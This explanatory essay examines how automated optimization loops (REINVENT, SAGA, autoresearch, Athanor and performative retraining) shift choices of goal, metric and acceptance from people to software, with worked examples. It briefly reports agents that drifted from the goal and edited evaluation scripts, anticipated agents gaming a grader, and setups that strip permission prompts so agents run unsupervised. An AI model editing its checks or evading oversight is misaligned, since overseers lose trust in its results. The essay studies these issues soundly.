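# When automated optimization loops stop being tools directed by a person

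## What does it mean for a person to direct an automated optimizer?

An automated optimizer is a computer program that searches through options and returns the ones that score best on some measure. Companies and laboratories use such programs to plan delivery routes, set prices, choose the next video for a viewer and design new molecules. In the simplest arrangement, a person directs the program by telling it what to look for, reading its answer and deciding what to do about it. Many organizations now connect the optimizer to other software and machines that carry out its suggestions, measure what happens and feed the measurements back, so the search continues without anyone reading each answer. The person may still be in charge of such a system, or she may be signing off on choices she no longer makes. Distinguishing the two requires a few terms for what directing consists of.

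A narrow optimizer searches for options that score high on one measure in one domain. A map app's route planner, for example, compares ways of getting from one address to another and ranks them by expected travel time. An automation loop is a pipeline in which software or machinery automatically carries out or tests a system's outputs, and the results feed the system's next step. For example, a news site's software might show different readers two headlines for the same story, count the clicks, and show the headline with more clicks to most later readers. A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A chatbot needs a scaffold to look up train times because its language model only produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into a web search and passes the results back to the model for another turn.

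An outer loop adjusts or selects another optimizer, for instance by changing its objective, settings or training data. Suppose the news site finds that readers abandon the winning stories after a few seconds, so it starts scoring stories by minutes read instead of clicks. Whether an editor or a program makes that change, it is part of an outer loop. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a system with both loops, in which a language model invents algorithms. The inner loop forms a hypothesis, rewrites the code and tests it on a schedule, with nobody present. The outer loop holds the benchmark settings and prompts, and a human may or may not guide it.

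### Displaying an answer and acting on it

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a research group concerned with dangerous AI, drew the distinction between tools and agents that later writers have argued over. In his account, both first calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a user, including A's likely consequences and which other actions scored well, while an agent executes A.

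Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. Because the software isn't instructed to maximize anything in the world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the driver. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that tools tend to give way to agents, gives a medical example in which a program labels chemical structures as likely or unlikely drugs, and doctors run the trials and decide what to give patients.

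The gap between the two procedures can be very small. In an email exchange a year before the critique, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a hypothetical, far more powerful Google Maps, which Karnofsky sketched as a few lines of code for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the research group. Simplified, the sketch runs like this:

```
for each possible action:
    predict its outcome from the data
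    score the outcome against the user's goal
    if this is the best score so far, keep the action
report(best action)
```

If the last line used `execute` instead of `report`, the same search would be an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Tallinn asked whether it would be rather trivial to make a slightly larger addition, a main loop that would use the predictor to maximize an explicit goal. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." His reservation was that a loop that could only send data over the internet might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. Earlier in the exchange, he had pointed out that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless somebody connects the car to it. The code change is small, but its consequences depend on what the program is connected to.

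Karnofsky's tool treats the data set D as fixed, although he allowed that people might let a tool gather more data over time, no longer reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. In an automation loop, D grows out of actions the program selects. The loop therefore differs from the tool procedure both in what happens to the answer and in what the next calculation starts from.

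### Six decisions

Karnofsky's distinction mainly concerns what happens after the calculation, but someone must first decide what to calculate. Target-setting, or deciding what a system optimizes, consists of six decisions, and a molecule-design program illustrates each one. REINVENT 4, a program from the drug company AstraZeneca, generates molecules as strings of characters and learns to generate higher-scoring ones. According to *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT*, AstraZeneca uses it in most of its drug discovery programmes. *Reinvent 4* (Loeffler, He and colleagues, 2024) works through a hypothetical search for compounds that inhibit the enzyme PDK1.

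The goal is what people want in the world, which in this example is a compound that inhibits PDK1. The program cannot measure that directly, so it needs a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in. Loeffler and colleagues combined a docking score, a simulated estimate of how well a molecule binds to the enzyme, with a standard rating of how drug-like the molecule looks. Constraints rule out options however well they score otherwise. A REINVENT user can list unwanted chemical patterns, and any molecule that contains one scores zero. Scope and resources determine where the program may search and how much searching it may do. In the example, it built molecules from scratch in batches of 128 for 50 rounds.

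Under REINVENT's stopping rule, a stage of a run ends when the score passes a maximum set by the user or when the permitted steps run out. In the second case, the whole run halts so that the user can check whether something has gone wrong. The user also decides which results are good enough to act on. The program writes every molecule to a file, including invalid and low-scoring ones, and the user sorts them. Loeffler and colleagues counted a molecule as favourable if its docking score was −8 kcal/mol or lower and its drug-likeness was at least 0.7, a choice they described as arbitrary.

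Of the six, the proxy metric enters the mathematics most directly. For each molecule T the program computes a score S(T) between 0 and 1 and from it a target likelihood:

`log P_target(T) = log P_prior(T) + σ × S(T)`

P_prior is the likelihood of T under a fixed model trained on known molecules, which keeps the output chemically plausible, and σ is a number the user chooses to set how heavily the score counts. The program then adjusts its generator to shrink the squared difference between the generator's log-likelihoods and these targets, so high-scoring molecules become more probable with each round. Loeffler and colleagues showed how closely the generator follows S. For 500 rounds they rewarded molecules of 1,500 daltons or more, far heavier than the drug-like molecules the prior had learned from. Then they changed only the scoring function, to favour molecules of 500 daltons or less, and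 by round 550 the generator was producing small molecules again.

### One program in three versions

Imagine a chemist working with a program like this in three successive versions. In version A, she reads a ranked list and chooses which molecules to make. The program repeatedly generates candidates, scores them and adjusts its search, but none reaches the laboratory unless she chooses it. By Karnofsky's definition, version A is a tool, even though REINVENT's documentation calls its generators "agents", a term reinforcement learning uses for any program that learns from rewards.

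In version B, robots make and test the top candidates, and the measurements retrain the model before the next round. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a real platform of this type at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It designs molecules with chosen properties, synthesizes them, measures the properties and repeats the cycle using the data. The properties include the colour of light a molecule absorbs most strongly and how fast it degrades under light. The Jensen Lab's *toward autonomous molecular discovery* adds that planning software proposes the synthesis routes and automated instruments purify and identify the products.

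In version C the program also rewrites its own scoring function. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that does this. A user types a goal in plain language, such as designing a new antibiotic that is potent, safe and possible to synthesize. A planning module proposes measurable objectives, a second module writes code to score them, an ordinary optimizer searches for candidates, and an analysis module inspects the results and reports to the planner. The analysis module can also end the run early if it judges that the goal has been met.

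Du and colleagues had a practical reason for automating the score. When they ran the optimizer alone with fixed objectives, it raised predicted antibacterial activity but returned molecules that looked much less like drugs. In the fully automatic run, the analysis module found a trade-off between activity and drug-likeness, and the planner added a score for metabolic stability and a drug-likeness filter. The researchers then synthesized SAGA's top 28 compounds. At a fixed dose, and combined with a substance that makes the bacteria more permeable, four of them suppressed more than 80 percent of *E. coli* growth, and one of the four did so with little toxicity to human cells. SAGA's own scores all came from computation, and people did the laboratory work, so it has version C's self-written score but not version B's robots, whereas the program in the running example has both.

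| Decision | Version A: ranked list | Version B: automatic testing and retraining | Version C: the program also rewrites its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chemist | Chemist | Chemist, in general terms |
| Proxy metric | Chemist | Chemist picks the properties; the retrained model predicts them | Program |
| Constraints | Chemist | Chemist, in advance | Chemist at the start; program adds and reweights |
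| Scope and resources | Chemist, including which molecules to make | Chemist sets the search space and budget; program picks each experiment | As in version B |
| Stopping rule | Chemist | Chemist writes it; program applies it | Program may stop when it finds the goal met; chemist sets the outer limit |
| Acceptance of results | Chemist, one molecule at a time | Program between rounds; chemist at the end | Program between rounds, by its own standard; chemist at the end |

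The chemist's name stays in the top row throughout, but she controls less and less of the work below it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides notation for describing what she still controls in version C, where λ is the scoring rule and x is a candidate molecule. The inner loop looks for the x with the highest score under the current rule, Ψ(x, λ). The outer loop changes λ, and an evaluation from outside the search, Φ(λ, x), checks whether the change was good. Φ may come from an experiment, a simulation or a broader goal. A chemist who has handed over λ but still supplies Φ has a real say in what the system ends up pursuing. If the program also supplies Φ, her only remaining influence is the wording of her original request. The same work cautions that an outer loop of language-model agents writing new objectives does not automatically behave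 like this two-level problem, and that automatic revision of the criteria makes a system harder to audit.

### Keeping some decisions and losing others

Real projects divide the six decisions in ways that no single scale of autonomy captures. SAGA alone has three modes. In co-pilot mode, scientists accept or revise both the analysis and the new objectives. In semi-pilot mode, they comment on the analysis and decide whether to continue, stop or change direction. They keep control of the stopping rule, but the program writes the objectives and so sets the proxy metric. In autopilot mode, the program runs without them. One of the scales that Tobias and Wahab present covers who sets the search space and who selects the experiments, but it has no separate entry for who writes the score. SAGA's users often set the search space themselves, for example to all small organic molecules, and leave the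 score to the software.

A person can do the physical work without directing the optimizer. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a search for aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a chosen target, in three cycles of about ten days at the bench. People ran the binding tests, sequenced 4,405 constructs over the campaign, and returned the raw counts. AI agents designed the candidates, diagnosed the failures, derived the constraints and scored the results without any human analysis. The people carried out the experiments, as Karnofsky's tool user would, but the software made most of the choices.

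A battery project at Microsoft and its partners divided the work differently. In *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*, Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues (2026) gave Discovery, a system of language-model agents, the task of improving an electrolyte, the liquid that stores charge in a flow battery. The researchers set the objectives, including a target window for the compound's redox potential (the voltage at which it takes up electrons) and a predicted solubility of at least −2 on a logarithmic scale. Discovery then ran three rounds unsupervised. Partway through, it set its own screening cut-offs, accepting candidates with a predicted solubility as low as −2.5. It left predicted redox potential out of the screen because the predictor's results did not match a rough experimental figure in the researchers' instructions. From four finalists, human chemists chose the compound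 that looked easiest to make. Its redox potential was 130 millivolts better than that of the project's baseline, a related compound from earlier published work. However, its reaction reversed poorly, a fault that none of Discovery's numerical predictors covered and that people found only after making and measuring the compound.

### A test for nominal approval

We can judge whether those chemists were directing the work or only approving it by asking how likely their decisions were to change the outcome. An approval is nominal when it would almost never change what happens. Its influence is roughly the chance that the person decides otherwise multiplied by the chance that deciding otherwise makes a difference. Suppose the chemist in version B refuses one batch in five, but the program nearly always resubmits a close copy the next morning, so only one refusal in twenty changes what the robots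 make. Her review then changes the outcome for one batch in a hundred, however conscientious she is.

A low refusal rate does not by itself show whether a person is directing the optimizer, since a chemist who has approved two hundred batches in a row may have seen only good ones. The first question must also cover bad proposals. If one batch had contained a serious flaw, would she have had the time and information to see it, and the authority to refuse? *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* observes that people check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more, which is a reason for doubt.

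The test applies to one decision at a time. The battery chemists pass it for their choice among the finalists, because they could easily have picked another one and would then have made a different compound. But they did not draw up the list of finalists, which were all close relatives of one molecule because Discovery had discarded the other lines of design in earlier rounds. That molecule was ahead partly because of a synthesis recipe that started from the wrong chemical core. Discovery did not catch the error, though the chemists managed to make the compound anyway.

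Who made a decision also affects how to classify any resulting harm, though the usual categories overlap and writers dispute their borders. Misuse is harm from a person using a system unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone sets a molecule-design program to look for poisons. An accident is harm from a system behaving in ways its designers and users did not intend, as when a software fault causes a laboratory robot to overheat a reaction. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues a goal that the people responsible for it did not intend, as if version C rewrote its score to reward molecules that pass the test without treating the disease. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition and would remain even if any one person behaved differently, as when laboratories across a field drop slow human checks because their rivals have.

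## How does the choice of target move from the person into the loop?

The chemist in the running example lost control over decisions in large steps, from one version of her program to the next. In documented systems, the steps are smaller, and each has a practical reason. The autoresearch project keeps the metric a person chose and automates the work around it. The Athanor system also lets AI agents choose what to work on next. SAGA, the design system that writes its own scoring code, revises the metric as well.

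### A fixed metric with everything else automated

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, published autoresearch in March 2026. It lets a coding agent, a language model whose scaffold allows it to edit files and run commands, experiment overnight on a program that trains a much smaller language model. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, built the project around three files. A person writes `program.md`, which gives the agent its instructions in plain English. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the small model's design and training code. Nobody edits `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and contains the evaluation. The loop then runs as follows:

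1. The agent picks an idea, such as adding layers to the small model, and edits `train.py`.
2. It runs the training code for exactly five minutes.
3. The evaluation code measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte. A lower number means better predictions.
4. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. The agent logs the result and starts again.

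Each run takes five minutes, so the agent completes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 while its user sleeps. The time limit keeps the experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, but it also narrows the target to the best model that one particular computer can train in five minutes. An edit that helps there might not help elsewhere. Karpathy checked this after a two-day run. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which also sped up the training of a larger model by 11 percent. The improvements carried over in that case, although the larger model was still fairly small.

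Some critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that also tune models through automatic experiments. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. This difference affects who chooses the target. The older methods usually search a range of settings or designs that a person has laid out in advance, while in autoresearch the person names a file and the agent works out what to change in it.

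Once the loop has started, it can run without human input. In his setup notes, Karpathy tells users to disable all permissions so the agent does not stop to ask before running a command. According to a guide from Verdent, a software vendor, he also wrote "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue" in the agent's instruction file, because the human might be asleep.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, kept that rule when they adapted the loop to design statistical models that AI systems can easily interpret. If the agent stopped anyway, the setup sent it the word "Continue." until the user decided it had done enough, typically after 50 to 200 rounds. The user still decided when to end the loop, but it kept running by default, whereas the chemist's ranked list leads to no laboratory work until the chemist acts on it.

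People can still control a lot through what they write beforehand. Singh and colleagues scored each statistical model partly on whether a language model could answer questions about it from its printed description. They foresaw that the agent might simply print the answers, so they forbade this in the instructions and reserved 157 of their 200 tests for checking the finished models.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated loop that ran 1,197 experiments on three tasks. After launch, people did not choose proposals, edit training code, override scores or repair failed trials. The loop kept only 45 of the proposals, but results improved on all three tasks. The largest gain was 38.7 percent, on a language-model benchmark. Part of it came from an agent that found a slow piece of code, because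 later agents used the time this saved to train on more data.

Another of the three tasks was to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, and a recipe counted only if its accuracy reached 96 percent. The agents cut the training time from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds, measured by a clock outside the code they could edit. The 96 percent threshold fixed the tradeoff between speed and accuracy for all 97 trials. With a lower threshold, the loop would have kept faster recipes that it rejected. Setting the threshold was therefore a substantive decision, even though nobody approved anything during the run.

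Karpathy expects the pattern to spread. In remarks that Kahn quotes, he wrote that an agent swarm can apply it to any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", and that humans "(optionally)" contribute at the edges. The need for efficient evaluation gives people a reason to choose metrics that a computer can calculate quickly, even if they care more about others.

### Choosing what to work on next

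A student told to raise her average still has to choose which subject to study and what to read. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents a similarly open one-sentence instruction to raise a small model's score as high as possible. Their job was post-training, which turns a language model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The score was the plain average of six tests, covering mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action.

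The agents were all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They could use public data but not another model as a teacher, and people gave them no research advice. They could not alter the evaluator and did not know about a second, hidden set of tests. In 104 hours they raised the average score from 15.9 to 67.3 on the tests they knew about, and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden ones. The original developer's instruction-following model of the same size scored 66.5 and 47.9, close enough that chance could explain the differences. The campaign cost about $12,000.

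The agents set targets that nobody had given them. Ten hours in, one agent counted how many of its model's unfinished answers were loops, in which the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. On logic puzzles, 238 of 292 unfinished answers were loops. Further training did not fix this, because the practice answers included some randomness and rarely looped, while in most of the tests the model always chose the most likely next word. The agent stopped that run and wrote a new procedure in which the model generated a quarter of its practice answers the same way as in those tests. With this change and a rebuilt set of practice problems, loops on a small validation set fell from 86 to 18, and the average score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents had adopted the new procedure within six hours of its first use.

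Reducing loops was a sensible sub-goal, and the agent had evidence for it. The agents had less evidence for their choice of training data, though the final score doesn't show this. Within the first hour, all four picked the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source, and none compared it with another source under otherwise equal conditions. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available. One agent noticed that some of the answers in its data looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. Later attempts to train on other data scored lower, so the agents dropped them and spent the last two days merging and refining models derived from that first choice.

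The average also didn't specify which skills to improve. The agents' model beat the developer's at multi-step action (95.6 to 81.8) but scored lower at logic (63.0 to 79.5) and mathematics (38.4 to 44.2). At one point an agent adjusted a merged model in a way that improved its logic but lost some general knowledge. Because Zhou and colleagues had weighted the six skills equally, any trade that raised the average counted as progress. Someone who wanted a mathematics tutor would have preferred different trades and needed a different metric to get them.

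The campaign's operator gave no research advice but still had a large effect through the rules. For nearly 16 hours the agents read one another's files without sharing any models. The operator then told them that the final result would be the team's best submission, a rule that predated the campaign but was missing from their documents. An agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later. From hour 21 onward, every new best model combined the training of several agents.

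Earlier versions of Athanor required an approval for each experiment. Zhou and colleagues removed that requirement, along with a central scheduler and a standard form for each recipe, because in their experience these controls constrained stronger agents more than they helped. They did not test this in a controlled comparison. They suggest that agents could next build the test suites themselves, with new checks against agents that learn to game the evaluator.

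### Drafting the target before the run starts

Agents can already draft the metric that a loop optimizes. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets doctors order medical-imaging software in plain language. One request was for help diagnosing skin lesions, with priority given to melanoma. A coding agent turns such a request into a specification that names the primary metric. The doctor can question or revise the specification before approving it. The metric then stays fixed for the whole run, which lasts up to 30 rounds of keep-or-discard experiments.

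A doctor can contribute a great deal to the choice of target. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a program that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays can learn to detect the drain instead. When Zhao and colleagues used clinicians' knowledge of this problem, the program's reliance on the shortcut, measured as a partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. A doctor who approved the specification without thinking of drains would have approved a worse target.

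In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, Ju (2026), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, left more of the drafting to an agent. Ju wanted to speed up a program that finds neighbouring points in particle-physics data. A coding agent turned a request a few lines long into the goal documents, including the correctness requirements and stopping conditions. When a second agent took over, Ju added one number, telling it not to stop until a search took less than 200 milliseconds. Ju picked the figure arbitrarily, partly because it might be out of reach and so would keep the agent trying.

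The second agent's fastest version broke the requirement that the results stay the same. It added numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences changed which points counted as neighbours. The original tests missed the error. An agent found and repaired it in a later audit that Ju authorized. The corrected program took 268 milliseconds, which missed the threshold but was faster than the version the second agent had inherited.

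### Rewriting the score during the run

Du and colleagues built SAGA for cases where the person's first score turns out to be poor. For the antibiotic search, they supplied the goal and initial objectives: high antibacterial activity, novelty and ease of synthesis, with low toxicity and little resemblance to known antibiotics. SAGA's planner can then add objectives and weight them. If the implementer, the module that writes the scoring code, finds no reliable way to compute an objective, it sends the planner a request to revise the list. The optimizer uses a language model to combine promising molecules into new ones and keeps those that score best.

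SAGA has three modes, which give scientists progressively less to review. In this task, the co-pilot run used chemists' comments to make the molecules easier to synthesize. The semi-pilot run first gave more weight to antibacterial activity and left strict chemical constraints for later. In autopilot, the analysis module found that the top molecules contained too many chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly, so the planner added a score for metabolic stability. Experts later examined that score and confirmed that it was correct.

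All three modes produced drug-like molecules with high predicted activity, which the optimizer with fixed objectives had failed to do. Du and colleagues judged the molecules on 11 measures hidden from the loop, so SAGA could not succeed merely by satisfying scores it had written itself. The new objectives also improved the results of AstraZeneca's program REINVENT 4, which suggests SAGA had found better targets, not just a better way to search.

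The laboratory results were more modest. Four of the 28 molecules tested were active, and the most potent worked at 16 micrograms per millilitre. Of the other three, only one showed minimal toxicity in both human cell lines at its effective dose, which was 128 micrograms per millilitre. Low predicted toxicity had been an objective from the beginning, but optimizing for it did not guarantee a safe molecule. The laboratory tests covered only SAGA's molecules, so the comparison with fixed objectives rests on computed scores.

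In other tasks, SAGA changed more of what people had asked for. In a search for magnets without rare-earth elements, the researchers had specified an index of supply risk. In the third round of the semi-pilot run, SAGA introduced a different index that penalizes rare earths directly and might replace the original. For a chemical plant design, they began with product purity as the only objective, and the optimizer added equipment that did not improve purity. SAGA corrected this by adding objectives such as capital cost. However, the designs depended heavily on the objectives' weights, and individual scores varied more when people were less involved.

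The six decisions fall differently in autoresearch, Athanor and SAGA's autopilot mode:

| Decision | autoresearch | Athanor | SAGA in autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Person | Operator, in one sentence | Person, in plain language |
| Proxy metric | Person | People set the overall score; agents devise their own sub-metrics | Person supplies first scores; program adds, replaces and reweights them |
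| Constraints | Person, in the instruction file | People, through the sandbox and data rules | Person at the start; program adds filters |
| Scope and resources | Person picks the file, computer and run length; agent picks each experiment | Operator sets hardware and hours; agents choose data, methods and what to run | Person sets the kind of candidate; program decides where to search |
| Stopping rule | Person interrupts the loop | Operator ends the campaign; agents end individual runs | Program may stop early; person sets the outer limit |
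| Acceptance of results | Agent keeps or discards each edit by the metric; person judges the final model | Agents pick their submissions; a preset rule picks the winner | Program ranks the finalists; people choose what to make |

### Are the program's objectives better than a person's?

SAGA's results show that automatic revision can repair an incomplete human score. A second objective-writing system gives a more mixed answer. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used AI agents to design solvers for a type of logic problem called 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy thousands of small conditions at once. The agents wrote new objectives as the search went on, and the system combined 42 of them in a weighted vote. Each objective ranked all the solvers, and objective i received a weight proportional to:

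`max(m_i, 0) × 0.9^(a_i)`

Here m_i is the objective's median rank correlation with the others, and a_i is its age in rounds. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. An objective that mostly disagrees with the rest gets no weight, and one that is ten rounds old counts about a third as much as a new one with the same m_i.

The vote revealed a flaw in the expert objective that the search had started with. That objective estimated a solver's speed on large problems partly from its speed on small ones. The system had tested one solver only on problems with up to 320 variables, yet the objective ranked it second out of 414, while the vote ranked it 172nd.

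However, the expert objective also produced the best solver in the study. When Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed and ran the same search, one run produced a solver that handled problems with 2,560 variables in about 497,000 steps, compared with 655,000 for the leading solver from the vote. A second run with the same settings reached only 640 variables. Two searches that used the full voting system reached 1,280 and 1,810. There are too few runs to show which approach does better on average, but the results give no reason to assume that a program's objectives will beat a good human one.

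Voting also cannot correct an error that most of the objectives share, because objectives that agree with each other gain weight. Zhang and colleagues consider this a particular risk when one language model writes all the objectives, as in their study. In early trials with fewer restrictions, the agents drifted from the goal and sometimes edited the evaluation scripts, so the final system limits what each agent can change.

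### Tracing a result to an objective

Even when the program's objectives are good, the person may no longer know which of them produced the result. In the antibiotic task, SAGA multiplied each molecule's scores together and drew its finalists from all the rounds. Suppose molecule A scores 0.9 for activity and 0.3 for drug-likeness, while molecule B scores 0.6 and 0.7. A ranks higher on activity alone, but B ranks higher when the two scores are multiplied, by 0.42 to 0.27. If the planner then adds a stability score, on which A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.5, A ranks higher again, by 0.24 to 0.21. A chemist who sees A ranked first cannot tell from the ranking that it is there because of a score she never asked for.

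She could find out by repeating the ranking with one score left out at a time, if the software had saved every version of the objectives. She would then know which score decided the order, but not whether that score was accurate. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* points out that the simulators behind such scores can be wrong too, so she would still have to make molecule A and test it.

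## Can a retraining loop steer the world toward an outcome nobody chose?

Unlike molecules, people often behave differently depending on what a program predicts about them. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used this example in *Performative Prediction* (2020) to introduce a theory of "performative" predictions, which change the outcomes they are meant to predict. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it, as when an official pronounces a couple married (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

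In a retraining loop, people change their behaviour in response to a model, and that changed behaviour becomes the data for the next model. The company running the loop may have chosen only a measure of accuracy, yet people can end up behaving in ways that nobody at the company chose. A loop tracks people when it fits each new model to their current behaviour, but it steers them when it selects some models over others because of how those models change what people do.

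### Retraining until nothing changes

Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. They write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people have reacted to it. Repeated retraining collects data from D(θ), finds the model with the lowest average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on those data, and puts that model to use:

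`θ_next = the θ' with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_now)`

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its use produces returns the same model. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data its own use would produce. "Optimum" refers only to the company's loss, so it doesn't imply that people are better off.

Suppose a video service uses a single number θ to predict how many minutes a week each subscriber will watch a series. When the prediction is higher, the service displays the series more prominently, which increases viewing. Average viewing is 10 + 0.5θ minutes. The variance, which measures how much subscribers differ, is 100 − 2θ, because prominent display makes casual viewers behave more like regular ones. The service penalizes each error by its square, so the best prediction for any fixed group of viewers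 is their average.

If the service starts with θ = 0, subscribers watch 10 minutes on average. It retrains, predicts 10 and displays the series more prominently, and viewing rises to 15. Its predictions then rise to 15 and 17.5 and eventually settle at 20, where viewing also averages 20 minutes and retraining changes nothing. Retraining only fits the model to what subscribers watch, yet it has doubled their viewing without anyone setting out to do so. In a survey of performative prediction, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers. The service's data match its prediction partly because the prediction itself increased viewing.

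Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point whenever `ε < γ/β`. The three constants have these meanings:

- ε is the strength of people's reaction. If the model moves by one unit, the distribution of data moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit.
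- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model move by one unit.

Each retraining leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the distance to the stable point. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition for convergence is that ε is below 1. In the video example, ε is slightly above 0.5 if viewing times follow a bell curve, and the distance to 20 halves with each retraining.

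When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. Each retraining then flips the prediction between 0 and 1, forever. Similarly, a navigation app might send every driver to the empty road, then send them all back when that road jams.

Strong reactions can also make predictions grow without limit. If each extra predicted minute added 1.5 minutes of viewing instead of 0.5, the service's predictions would grow from 10 minutes to 25, then 47.5, and so on. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis doesn't cover reactions this strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proved that a large enough penalty on big predictions stops the growth. With a penalty weight of 1, the predictions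 would settle at 20 minutes, half of the 40 that subscribers would by then be watching.

Hardt's main result is fairly reassuring about where such loops end up. He assumes that part of each outcome, such as a video's quality, does not depend on the model, and he calls this part the stable signal. If feedback is equally strong for every video, the final predictions are proportional to the stable signal and rank the videos correctly by quality.

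In his formula for unequal feedback, each prediction settles at s/(1 − b) if there is no penalty, where s is the number of minutes people would watch anyway and b is the strength of the feedback. A series with s = 10 and b = 0.5 settles at 20, while one with s = 8 and b = 0.7 settles at about 27. The less appealing series takes the top place because display affects it more, even if nobody at the service preferred it.

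The service's engineers could detect this from their own records. Hardt showed that three successive models are enough to work out b. In the original example, the predictions 10, 15 and 17.5 differ by 5 and then by 2.5. The ratio of these differences is 0.5, which an engineer can use to calculate the stable point of 20 before the loop reaches it. The method assumes that nothing else changes people's habits in the meantime, which is unlikely to hold for a real audience.

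### Tracking people and steering them

Plain retraining stops at 20, but 20 is not the performative optimum. The expected loss is the variance plus the squared gap between the prediction and the average:

`loss(θ) = (100 − 2θ) + (10 − 0.5θ)²`

| Prediction θ | Average viewing | Variance | Squared gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 15 | 80 | 25 | 105 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 70 | 6.25 | 76.25 |
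| 18 | 19 | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 22 | 21 | 56 | 1 | 57 |
| 24 | 22 | 52 | 4 | 56 |
| 26 | 23 | 48 | 9 | 57 |

At 24 the prediction is two minutes too high, but the loss is lower because subscribers have become more alike and so easier to predict. If the variance had stayed at 100, 20 would have been both the stable point and the optimum.

Retraining cannot find 24, because it compares candidates on data that already exist. Among subscribers who have reacted to a prediction of 20, a prediction of 24 has a loss of 76, the sum of a variance of 60 and a squared gap of 16. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's loss into its loss on current data and the change in that loss once people react. For the move from 20 to 24, these are 76 and −20, which gives 56. They use "learning" for reducing the loss on current data, called tracking here, and "steering" for reducing the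 loss by changing the data. *Performative Power* (2022) drew the same distinction a year earlier and noted that it applies to objectives other than accuracy.

Now suppose the service adds an outer loop. It gives separate groups of subscribers the predictions 18, 20 and 22, waits for their habits to adjust, and keeps the version with the lowest realized loss. The losses are 65, 60 and 57, so it keeps 22. It then tries 20, 22 and 24, and keeps 24. In the next round, 22 and 26 both have a loss of 57, which is higher than the loss for 24, so it keeps 24 again. The loop reaches 24 by deploying several models and comparing their losses, without forecasting how subscribers will react.

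The person who chose the metric may not notice any difference, since the service still scores accuracy by the same formula, but she has lost some control over what the formula rewards. When the service tested models on old data, a model could win only by predicting subscribers better. Now that the service accepts new models based on live results, a model can also win by making subscribers more alike.

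A company can also pursue the performative optimum on purpose, in which case somebody has at least decided to take people's reactions into account. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) pointed out that stable models can be far from optimal and developed algorithms that minimize the loss after people react. For losses that don't change too abruptly with the data, Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable point and an optimum is at most proportional to ε, which measures how strongly people react to the model. Pursuing the optimum therefore gains little where people barely react.

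### An incentive that an outer loop exposed

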